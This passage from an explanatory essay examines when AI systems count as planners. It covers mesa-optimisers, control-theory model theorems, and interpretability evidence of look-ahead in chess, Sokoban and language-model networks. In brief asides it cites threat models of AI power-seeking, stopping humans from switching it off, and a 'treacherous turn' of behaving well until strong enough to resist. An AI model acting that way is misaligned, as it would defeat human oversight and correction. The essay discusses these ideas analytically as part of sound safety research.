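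Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on neural networks that acquire such a search during training, which they call mesa-optimisers. The training procedure also searches, for network settings that score well, but its objective may differ from the network's. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red. A network trained to reach doors might learn to search for red things, and in a maze with blue doors it would then navigate skilfully to red objects instead of the doors. In their analogy with evolution, plants follow heuristics that natural selection has tested, while humans also pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children.

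Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines "agentic planning" to support an argument about AI systems taking power from humans. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and then carries out those plans. Its processing only has to be close enough to choosing actions for their modelled consequences that this description predicts what it does. It doesn't need an explicit objective or a particular algorithm. Carlsmith's main example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, as opposed to someone pulling a hand off a hot stove.

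By this test, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies, and so does MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plans with it. Thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, a program that carried out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft without clearly representing their consequences. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one does not qualify on that basis, since it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. In a later essay, Carlsmith makes this a separate condition, since a system that can plan may not be using a plan to choose its actions in a given case.

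Carlsmith's argument about power requires "strategic awareness" as well as agentic planning. The models a system plans with must predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

Before he proposed goal-models, Richard Ngo had listed six properties that make a system more of an agent:

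- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones
- consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are distant or far in the future
- coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best
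- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change

Ngo treats these as matters of degree, and a system can count as goal-directed without scoring highly on all of them. A chess program scores highly on planning and consequentialism but has no self-awareness, and nothing beyond the board affects its choices. Scale depends on how a system thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly improve the odds of getting one by ordering ten, but most people never think of doing so because they want a coffee, not the highest probability of getting one.

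These definitions cover different systems. Bratman's requires lasting commitments, while Hubinger and colleagues require a particular kind of computation, which may take less than a second. Carlsmith's strategic awareness and Ngo's self-awareness and scale concern what the planner knows and cares about, and a system can plan very well without them. Someone who shows that a network searches internally has therefore shown only that it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and still has to show that it models its own situation and plans far enough ahead for power to be useful.

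### Selection and control

Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition of an optimiser covers only one of two things people call optimisation. In selection, a process can generate any candidate, evaluate it and discard it. Trying one candidate doesn't affect the quality of the next, and only the final answer matters. In control, every choice counts and changes what is possible later. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets only one flight, so an observer judging how well it steered has to compare that flight with hypothetical ones.

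Demski arranges five things in order. A bottle cap does its job without sensing or moving anything. A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with many sensors and responses but no obvious place where it stores a target. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but it probably calculates its course from a formula rather than comparing possible courses. A chess program evaluates a great many moves.

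The chess program is also a controller, since it plays one game and can't take moves back. Demski observes that this combination is common because the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Engineers also use search to find good controllers, for example by training a network to steer a robot in a physics simulator. A clever search must also decide which candidate to examine next, and it can't get back the time it spends on a bad one.

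A controller with a search inside it can succeed at planning but fail at control. If the robot's map leaves out the U-shaped wall, breadth-first search finds a six-step route straight to the target, the best possible on that map. But on the real floor, the robot takes three steps and stops in the same dead end as the robot with no map.

Demski thinks that things become agent-like somewhere below the chess program. Demski also suggests that a powerful controller without any search could still end up badly at odds with what its designers wanted, though not through an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. If so, the two kinds of agency would lead to different kinds of failure. This is a conjecture, and Demski cautioned that nobody understood mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about it.

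The distinction has no exact formulation yet. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, so the quality of the feedback doesn't define it. Demski preferred to say that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control, but natural selection fits this badly because it acts on living populations throughout the process. Demski ends by considering that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, both suited to chess programs.

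### Stored answers and fresh ones

Suppose an engineer runs the breadth-first search once, outward from the target, and paints an arrow on each of the other 53 free squares to show the next step of a shortest route. A robot that follows the arrows reaches the target in twelve steps without comparing anything. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this kind of method amortised, because the work of solving the problem is spread over all the later uses. Direct optimisation works out an answer for each new situation. Machine learning systems mostly store their answers in a learned function, which also gives answers for cases outside the training data.

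The arrows and the search produce the same behaviour until something changes. If the arrows lead north around the wall and someone blocks row 7 in column 6, the robot following them walks six steps and stops in front of the new obstacle. A robot that searches an updated map goes round the south side, which also takes twelve steps. If the target moves, the searching robot needs one new search, whereas arrows for every possible target would take 54 × 53 = 2,862 entries.

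Many systems lie between these extremes. The engineer could write on each square its true walking distance to the target. The robot that got stuck would then take the twelve-step route while still looking only one step ahead, because most of the planning was done when the distances were worked out. AlphaGo combines the two methods in a similar way. Its trained networks suggest good moves and estimate the value of positions, and its search uses these results to choose a move. People also mix the two. According to the Conjecture essay, cognitive science research finds that they rely on stored responses when a task is familiar or their minds are busy, and can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

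The essay predicted that the two methods would differ in safety because a direct optimiser with enough computation can do things unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised system should mostly stay close to the solutions it learned from. The claim about direct optimisers seems sound. The claim about amortised systems depends on how well the learned function generalises to unfamiliar cases and whether it contains a search of its own. The essay predicted that this generalisation would be limited, and it acknowledged that an internal search was possible.

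### What counts as search

Researchers also disagree about whether search has to involve trying out candidates. In the heated room example, a program could look for the heating that holds the room at 20 degrees when it is 10 outside by using the room's equation to simulate 0 units of heating, then 1, then 2, until it found that 10 works. It could also solve 10 − 20 + u = 0 to get u = 10. Both methods use the same world model and reach the same answer, but the second doesn't involve trying candidates, so the narrower definition of search excludes it.

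On a broader view, search is any general-purpose method that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Supporters point out that people working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and may directly consider only a few dozen solutions. A narrow definition would therefore make expert human reasoning a poor example of search. Critics object that the broad view covers almost any way of solving problems, including routine procedures for solving equations.

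Some planners were built to avoid search altogether. In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, Pollock (1998) describes an experimental planner that reasons its way to a plan, drawing provisional conclusions and withdrawing them if it finds an objection. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, he also argues that plans can't be compared straightforwardly by expected value and that realistic agents can't aim for optimal ones. One difficulty is that a plan for this afternoon and a plan for the whole year cover different lengths of time, so the higher total expected value doesn't show which is better.

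A definition based on results, by contrast, includes too much. *Searching for Search* (2022) considers the idea that optimisation means moving from many possible starting points to a small set of end points. An image classifier does this when it turns millions of pictures into a few labels, but it isn't what people worried about mesa-optimisers have in mind. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have the coherent objectives they worry about. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) concludes that looking for search inside neural networks is so "conceptually fraught" that it may not be worth pursuing.

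For forecasting, Carlsmith's standard avoids much of this trouble, because it depends on whether a system's choices follow from their consequences, whatever method the system uses. An evaluator can change the consequences in a way nobody prepared the system for and see whether its choices change accordingly. When someone blocks the northern route, the robot with the updated map passes and the arrow-follower fails. A program that solves the heating equation also passes if the outside temperature changes. Passing is a matter of degree, since a system might cope with a blocked corridor but not with a new floor plan. The result also depends on whether the evaluator thinks of changes that the stored answers don't already cover.

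### Trial and error in the world

Trying several keys in a lock is search even by the narrow definition, but it is not planning, because each result comes from the lock and not from a prediction. Demski classes a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds as control because every pull wins or loses real money, although the problem resembles selection in that the machines stay the same from one pull to the next. Training a robot in a physics simulator is closer to planning, since the robot can fall over a thousand times there without damage.

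This difference matters to anyone watching for dangerous behaviour. A burglar who tries every door on a street may wake someone. A burglar who first uses a map and the neighbours' routines to work out which house will be empty might try only one door, so the neighbours would get no warning from failed attempts.

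## When control requires a world model

Unlike a thermostat, a planner needs a world model. According to an old argument in cybernetics, however, any controller that does its job well must contain a model of what it controls. If that were true, a good feedback controller would already have one of the two main ingredients of planning and would lack only search. Several theorems support some version of this claim, but what they show depends on what counts as a model and how much the controller has to achieve.

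### The good regulator theorem

The most famous of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a system whose states occur with fixed frequencies, a regulator that responds to each state, and an outcome that depends on the state and the response. Regulation is optimal when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy, −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

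Suppose the outside temperature is always 0, 5 or 10 degrees, and a regulator reads it and sets the heating. By the room equation, the room settles at the outside temperature plus the heating, so settings of 20, 15 and 10 units, respectively, always give 20 degrees. If the regulator sometimes chose 19 units instead of 20 on the coldest days, the room would sometimes settle at 19 degrees. Always choosing 20 units on those days would make the outcomes less varied, so that regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a given state only if the outcome stays the same. It could then drop all but one of those responses without any loss, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state.

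Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. In the example, the "model" is a list of three settings. They accepted that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but considered those needlessly complex. They also inferred that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

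Being a "function" of the system's state is too weak a condition to support that inference. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that every putt goes in. Always holding the putter at 63 degrees is then optimal, and that constant angle counts as a function of the hole's position. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies the system's state into its output would also count. Low entropy does not require a good outcome either, since settings of 30, 25 and 20 units would hold the room at a constant 30 degrees.

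The theorem also has little bearing on simple feedback. The controller with a gain of 4 lets the room settle at 18 or 16 degrees depending on the weather, so it isn't optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Conant and Ashby considered feedback primitive because an error has to occur before the correction can start. They noted that when icy air blows past a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

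Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some information, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which problem it has to solve. The new theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them.

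Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states. For example, suppose a caretaker reads a weather report in the morning and throws it away. In the evening, the caretaker learns the price of protecting the pipes, which would cost 100 euros to repair if they froze. If the price is always 30 euros, the caretaker only has to remember whether the chance of frost is above 0.3. If the price could be any amount, the caretaker has to remember the chance itself. A caretaker who forgot whether it was 0.4 or 0.5 would not know whether to pay 45 euros for protection.

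This model is much richer than a list of settings, but it is still less than a planner needs. The caretaker remembers how likely frost is, but the proof assumes that the caretaker also knows what protecting the pipes would do. A thermostat doesn't meet the conditions because it has only one problem to solve and nothing to store for later.

### A copy of the disturbance

The internal model principle is roughly that, to perfectly cancel every disturbance of a certain class, a feedback controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the principle for linear systems in 1976, and others have since extended it.

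The room with the accumulated-error term shows how this works. Its controller was

u = 4(20 − T) + 0.5S, with dS/dt = 20 − T

A constant outside temperature w obeys the equation dw/dt = 0. Once the room is at exactly 20 degrees, dS/dt is also 0, so S obeys the same equation as w. S therefore stays constant and keeps supplying the heat the room needs, even though no error is left to correct.

The proof uses the same idea. When regulation is perfect, the error is zero, so it carries no information about the disturbance. The heating must still match the weather, so something inside the controller has to produce the matching signal without relying on the error. That part must change over time as the disturbance does.

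A different kind of disturbance therefore needs a different copy. If the outside temperature falls steadily by 1 degree an hour, S must grow by 2 an hour to keep up. It grows only when there is an error, so the room settles 2 degrees too cold. A second accumulator that adds up S would remove this error if its weight were small enough to keep the loop stable. If the outside temperature rises and falls by 5 degrees over each day, the room swings by about 1 degree either way. The controller would need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period to remove that swing completely.

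Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out each assumption behind a more general version of the principle. The system consists of an environment that produces disturbances, the thing under control, and the controller. Wherever the system starts, it must eventually reach the target states and stay there. Once it is on target, the controller must run without responding to the thing it controls. These assumptions imply that the settled controller is a simplified copy of the whole settled system, including the controller itself. To conclude that it models the environment in particular, we must also assume that, after everything settles, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. The room in steady weather meets this condition, but Baltieri and colleagues find the condition strong and hard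 to justify in general.

The requirement that the controller stop responding also excludes many real machines. If the readings are noisy and the target is a range, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within it. An ordinary thermostat, which clicks on and off around 20 degrees, never stops responding to the room, so the principle gives no reason to think the thermostat contains a model.

Baltieri and colleagues then connect this kind of model with the beliefs that many cognitive scientists attribute to brains. In Bayesian filtering, a system keeps a running estimate of something it can't see directly and revises the estimate with each observation. They prove that one can interpret any settled controller covered by the principle as a Bayesian filter. The interpretation pairs each state of the controller with the set of environment states that could accompany it, as if the controller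 believed the environment was in one of them. In the settled room, S = 20 would mean that it is 10 degrees outside, and S = 40 would mean that it is 0 degrees. As the controller's state changes, these beliefs change as Bayesian reasoning requires. The filter is very simple, though, because its observations never affect its beliefs and it lists possibilities without giving them probabilities.

The person analysing the system also supplies the pairing, which need not correspond to any mechanism that does the estimating. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers have built many artificial systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model.

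Two of Thobani's examples show how easily such interpretations can be found. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring varies one-to-one with the height of the ground, and Thobani shows that the spring can satisfy all the conditions of the principle. But a rider can't use it to predict the bumps ahead, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it. In the other example, waves on a beach alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock into the sea. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's position and the time, so there is a mapping from the waves to suitably grouped states of the rock, but nobody would call the rock a model of the sea. Thobani proposes that a genuine model must produce predictions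 that someone or something can use to guide its behaviour.

The accumulated error S does better than the rock, because the heating depends on it. But S reflects only how much heat the weather requires, not what the heater does. Nobody could work out from S, for example, that warming the room before a power cut would help. A planner needs information about what its own actions would change, but a controller can cancel a disturbance perfectly without it.

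### Many goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the effects of actions. The theorem shows a limit to the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without internal representations.

In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the probability P of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent can see the present state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible accidents, such as a robot breaking itself. A world model here is a table of estimates of P for every combination of state, action and next state, which is what a planner would use.

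The agent can take many goals. A goal might be a sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The depth n is the largest number of steps in any sequence the agent can handle, where a step is a sub-goal that may take many actions. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. Theorem 1 states that, for n greater than 1, an observer can work out an estimate of every P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

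√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 at goal depth n = 51 and 0.03 at n = 501. With δ = 0.9, the bound reaches 0.03 at about n = 4,500, so even a poor agent reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

The proof uses either-or goals that force the agent to bet on how its environment works. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and a robot must step left or right and then try the door 25 times. It succeeds if it steps left and the door opens at most k times, or if it steps right and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only decision is the first step. If k is 0 it should step right, and if k is 25 it should step left. A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 18, because the chance of at most 17 openings is 0.49 and the chance of at most 18 is 0.66. An observer who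 has never seen the door can subtract a half from 18 and divide by 25, which gives 0.70. A robot with δ = 0.1 might switch at 17 instead, and the estimate would be 0.66. Repeating this for every action in every state fills in the table.

The first step has to be right before the robot has tried the door, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that succeed only after practice. It also guarantees little about rare events. If P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 501, the error bound is about 0.002, or twice the probability. An agent could be very capable by this standard and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

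Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the probabilities they recovered were off by an average of 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps, and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not how well it would work on agents built without one.

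Their Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal only for goals about the next state. Suppose two levers open a door with the same probability, and a robot's goal is to have the door open at the next moment. Always pulling the left lever is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so the robot's behaviour is no evidence of how high the probability is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough bound on P from the policy of any such agent.

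*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that act partly at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin for its first step would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 501.

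Cifuentes shows that the result holds even if the agent can't fully observe its environment and might never know where it is. It holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. The robot can wander at random until it happens to try the door often enough, and needs to know the odds only for its first step. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the robot observes, because in a world where everything looks the same, a robot could be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the world.

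Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal has only two alternatives, such as the door opening twice in a row or failing to open once. If the door opens with probability P, a perfect agent prefers the two openings when P² is greater than 1 − P, so its choice shows whether P is above or below about 0.62. Varying the required numbers of openings and failures narrows the range further.

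### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The robot that followed painted arrows illustrates the difference. Given a set of arrows for every possible target, anyone could redraw the floor plan. Squares without arrows are walls, and on any other square, the arrow for a neighbouring target points straight at that target. The arrows therefore contain a complete world model, but the robot only reads the arrow under it and takes one step.

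Similarly, the observer in the proof extracts the model by asking about many goals and combining the answers. The agent itself may never combine them. By Thobani's standard, the information becomes a genuine model only if the agent can use it as a prediction to guide its actions.

One reply is that no real system could store so many answers. Twenty-five attempts at a single door can produce 2^25, or about 34 million, sequences of success and failure, and an either-or goal divides these between its two alternatives. A system that handles such goals throughout a building must work out at least some answers as it needs them, and the obvious way is to consult a model. This is a good reason to suspect planning, but it doesn't prove it, because training might have compressed the answers into a learned function that gives the right first step without comparing alternatives. Researchers have to look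 inside the system to find out, as they have done with some networks that turned out to plan.

The procedure can also miss a model that exists. An agent that knows its environment well but makes mistakes in planning might fail too many goals to meet the theorem's conditions, and its choices would then not reliably show what it knows.

### Breadth and depth instead of loops

Whether a system needs a world model depends on how many different goals it can achieve on request and how many steps those goals take, not on whether it has a feedback loop. The general agents in Theorem 1 observe the state after every action, so they have a feedback loop just as the thermostat does, but only the agents need a model.

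A thermostat may hold a house at 20 degrees for thirty years, but this does not count as depth because it repeats the same immediate correction throughout. By contrast, a heating controller that could follow any temperature schedule through any pattern of announced power cuts would need information equivalent to the room equation to choose well from the start, such as how fast the room cools and how much each setting warms it.

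An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes in its environment than to cope with new goals. Richens and colleagues compare their Theorem 1, which concerns new goals, with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt when the environment starts to work differently. Those agents need a causal model, so they must know what causes what, as well as what tends to follow each action. Theorem 1 doesn't require agents to have one. A robot that finds its way after someone blocks a corridor has therefore shown more knowledge than one that handles new targets on an unchanged floor.

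So it is only weakly reassuring that an AI system was designed without a world model. If the system succeeds at a wide range of long tasks without practice, its policy probably contains the information a planner would need, however its developers trained it. But the theorem covers only the environment in which the system is competent. A program that could achieve any goal on a Go board would have to contain a model of Go, but it could still lack what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

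## Planning inside trained networks

The theorem that general agents contain world models does not show whether they plan with those models. Engineers have converted planners into stored reactions that produce the same behaviour, but researchers have also found plans inside networks that nobody designed to plan.

### Turning a planner into a table

Model predictive control is an engineering method based on planning. At each step, the controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the resulting state. Chemical plants have used the method for decades, but a small or fast device may not have time for the computation.

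In 2002, Alberto Bemporad and three colleagues showed how to do the computation beforehand for systems with a linear model, linear limits on states and actions, and a quadratic cost. Their method divides the possible states into a finite number of regions, each with a simple linear formula for the best first action. The device only has to find the region that contains its current state and apply the formula. Engineers call this explicit model predictive control.

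Suppose a well-insulated cold store is x degrees too warm. Each hour a machine changes its temperature by u degrees, where u can be anything from −1 to 1:

next x = x + u

A planner looks two hours ahead and tries to keep both the errors and the effort small, by minimising

x₁² + x₂² + u₀² + u₁²

where x₁ and x₂ are the errors after one and two hours, and u₀ and u₁ are the two actions. It is easiest to start from the second hour. If the machine's limits allow, the best second action removes half the remaining error, which adds x₁²/2 to the cost. The first action must therefore minimise u₀² + 1.5(x + u₀)², which gives u₀ = −0.6x. When that is more than the machine can do, the best choice is full power. The whole planner reduces to three rules:

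- if x is above 5/3, u = −1
- if x is between −5/3 and 5/3, u = −0.6x
- if x is below −5/3, u = 1

If the store starts 4 degrees too warm, the planner and the three rules both reduce the excess to 3, 2, 1, 0.4 and then 0.16 degrees, so nobody could tell from the thermometer which device was running. The middle rule is an ordinary feedback controller with a gain of 0.6.

Now suppose someone installs a machine four times as powerful, so that next x = x + 4u. When the store is 1 degree too warm, the stored rules still set u to −0.6, which makes the store 1.4 degrees too cold. The next correction makes it 1.96 degrees too warm. The machine then alternates between full cooling and full heating, and the store swings between about 2 degrees too warm and 2 degrees too cold. A planner with the new equation recalculates, sets u to about −0.24, and brings the store within 0.06 degrees of the target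 in an hour. A planner with the old equation would fail too, like the robot whose map left out the wall.

### Chess without search

Chess has far too many positions to store in a table, but a network can learn to approximate one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. To play, the program predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

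The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the thinking time it had used to produce the estimates.

Some of the program's weaknesses appeared in positions where it needed a plan and good estimates of single moves were not enough. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves could get the top score, so the program might switch between ways of winning and let the game end in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves. The program also could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into a draw by repetition.

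This is an example of strong play without explicit search, but it does not show that the network did no search internally. A 16-layer network could carry out several steps of look-ahead.

### Three grades of evidence

Researchers looking for plans inside a network can find three kinds of evidence:

- **Decoding.** They can read the network's future actions from its internal activity.
- **Intervention.** When they change the decoded plan, the network's behaviour changes to match.
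- **Comparison.** The network generates several alternatives and selects one according to where each leads.

Decoding a network's future outputs from its internal activity is, on its own, weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity, could probably predict the model's outputs many steps ahead, although the task needs no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

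Intervening on a network's internal representations can show that the network uses the information in them, but the same test would also succeed on a system that retrieved one ready-made plan from memory and followed it. Showing planning agency requires evidence that the network compares alternative plans.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with an explicit search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the squares involved in that move.

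They started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela's network solved. In these puzzles, the player makes a first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a third move. Three experiments tested whether the network used the third move when choosing the first:

1. They altered a detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and copied the resulting activity for one square into a run on the original position. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's own landing square, even the most sensitive square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
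2. They set to zero a single number that governs how much information flows from the third move's landing square to the first's. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles this one change lowered the log odds by over 1.5.
3. They trained a probe to predict the third move, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random settings.

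The probe provides decoding, and the other two experiments provide limited intervention. They damage the information about the third move, but a stronger test would replace it with a different third move and check whether the first move changes to suit it. Jenner and colleagues did not test for comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence for it, reporting that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position.

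Nobody built a planner into this network, but it was trained to match the choices of a search program, which is a planner, so its look-ahead is less surprising. The puzzles were chosen to make look-ahead likely, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move.

Look-ahead inside the network does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at a middle layer but ended up choosing a wrong one. They repeated the three tests on 8,648 such positions and found that look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. In 97% of these positions, the network's separate estimate of who was winning also rated the right move above the one it chose.

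The right moves in the chess puzzles were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, but the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues found that its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they shifted the network's activity against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. So a network can find a good move by looking ahead and then play a different one out of something like habit.

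### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban using only reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in world model or search and no planner to imitate, so it is a cleaner test than Leela of whether planning can emerge from training.

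The team trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added activity meaning "never" along the short route and activity pointing down the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of trials, and in another set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. This is stronger intervention evidence than in chess, because the researchers inserted a different plan and the network carried it out.

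Bush and colleagues gave only examples. In one, arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route, then shifted to a longer one that worked.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The analysis didn't need probes, because some of the network's channels, called path channels, each represent a direction of movement. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Clearing the stored activity of all 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

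The network builds its plans by extending routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The connections that extend the routes encode where each push would move a box, so they form part of a world model. When a route hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it, and another route can then replace it.

When two routes are equally good, the network represents both at first. Each representation suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both representations stayed active. The network therefore generates alternatives and selects one, which is the best evidence of comparison in any of these studies.

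The network compares routes in an unusual way. Training penalised every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the activity along a route does not measure its length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. That seems reasonable if favouring routes that connect sooner counts as scoring them, but less so if the definition requires an objective represented somewhere in the network.

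### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or choose it first and write towards it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The paper broke down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Given the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

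When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Changing the features affected the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break.

This is good evidence of decoding and intervention. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiments do not show that the model predicted the line each would produce and picked the better one. The team also found planned words in only about half the poems it examined, either because the model did not always plan or because the method missed some plans.

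Studies of other models in 2026 gave mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another, then added this difference as the model processed the end of a first line. In one model, this changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words in the middle of a second line lead up to its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the second line's last word, then had the model supply a new last word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, including for lines written after the change. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal in language models.

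Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious, requiring a plan to affect the words before the goal as well as the goal itself. In a simple test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". Of the five models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family whose features they studied, only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Features for the coming word were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely.

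Changing the rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models often changed the rhyme in a couplet, but the rest of the new line led to the new rhyme no better than the original line had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the largest model they studied this way rarely plans several words ahead.

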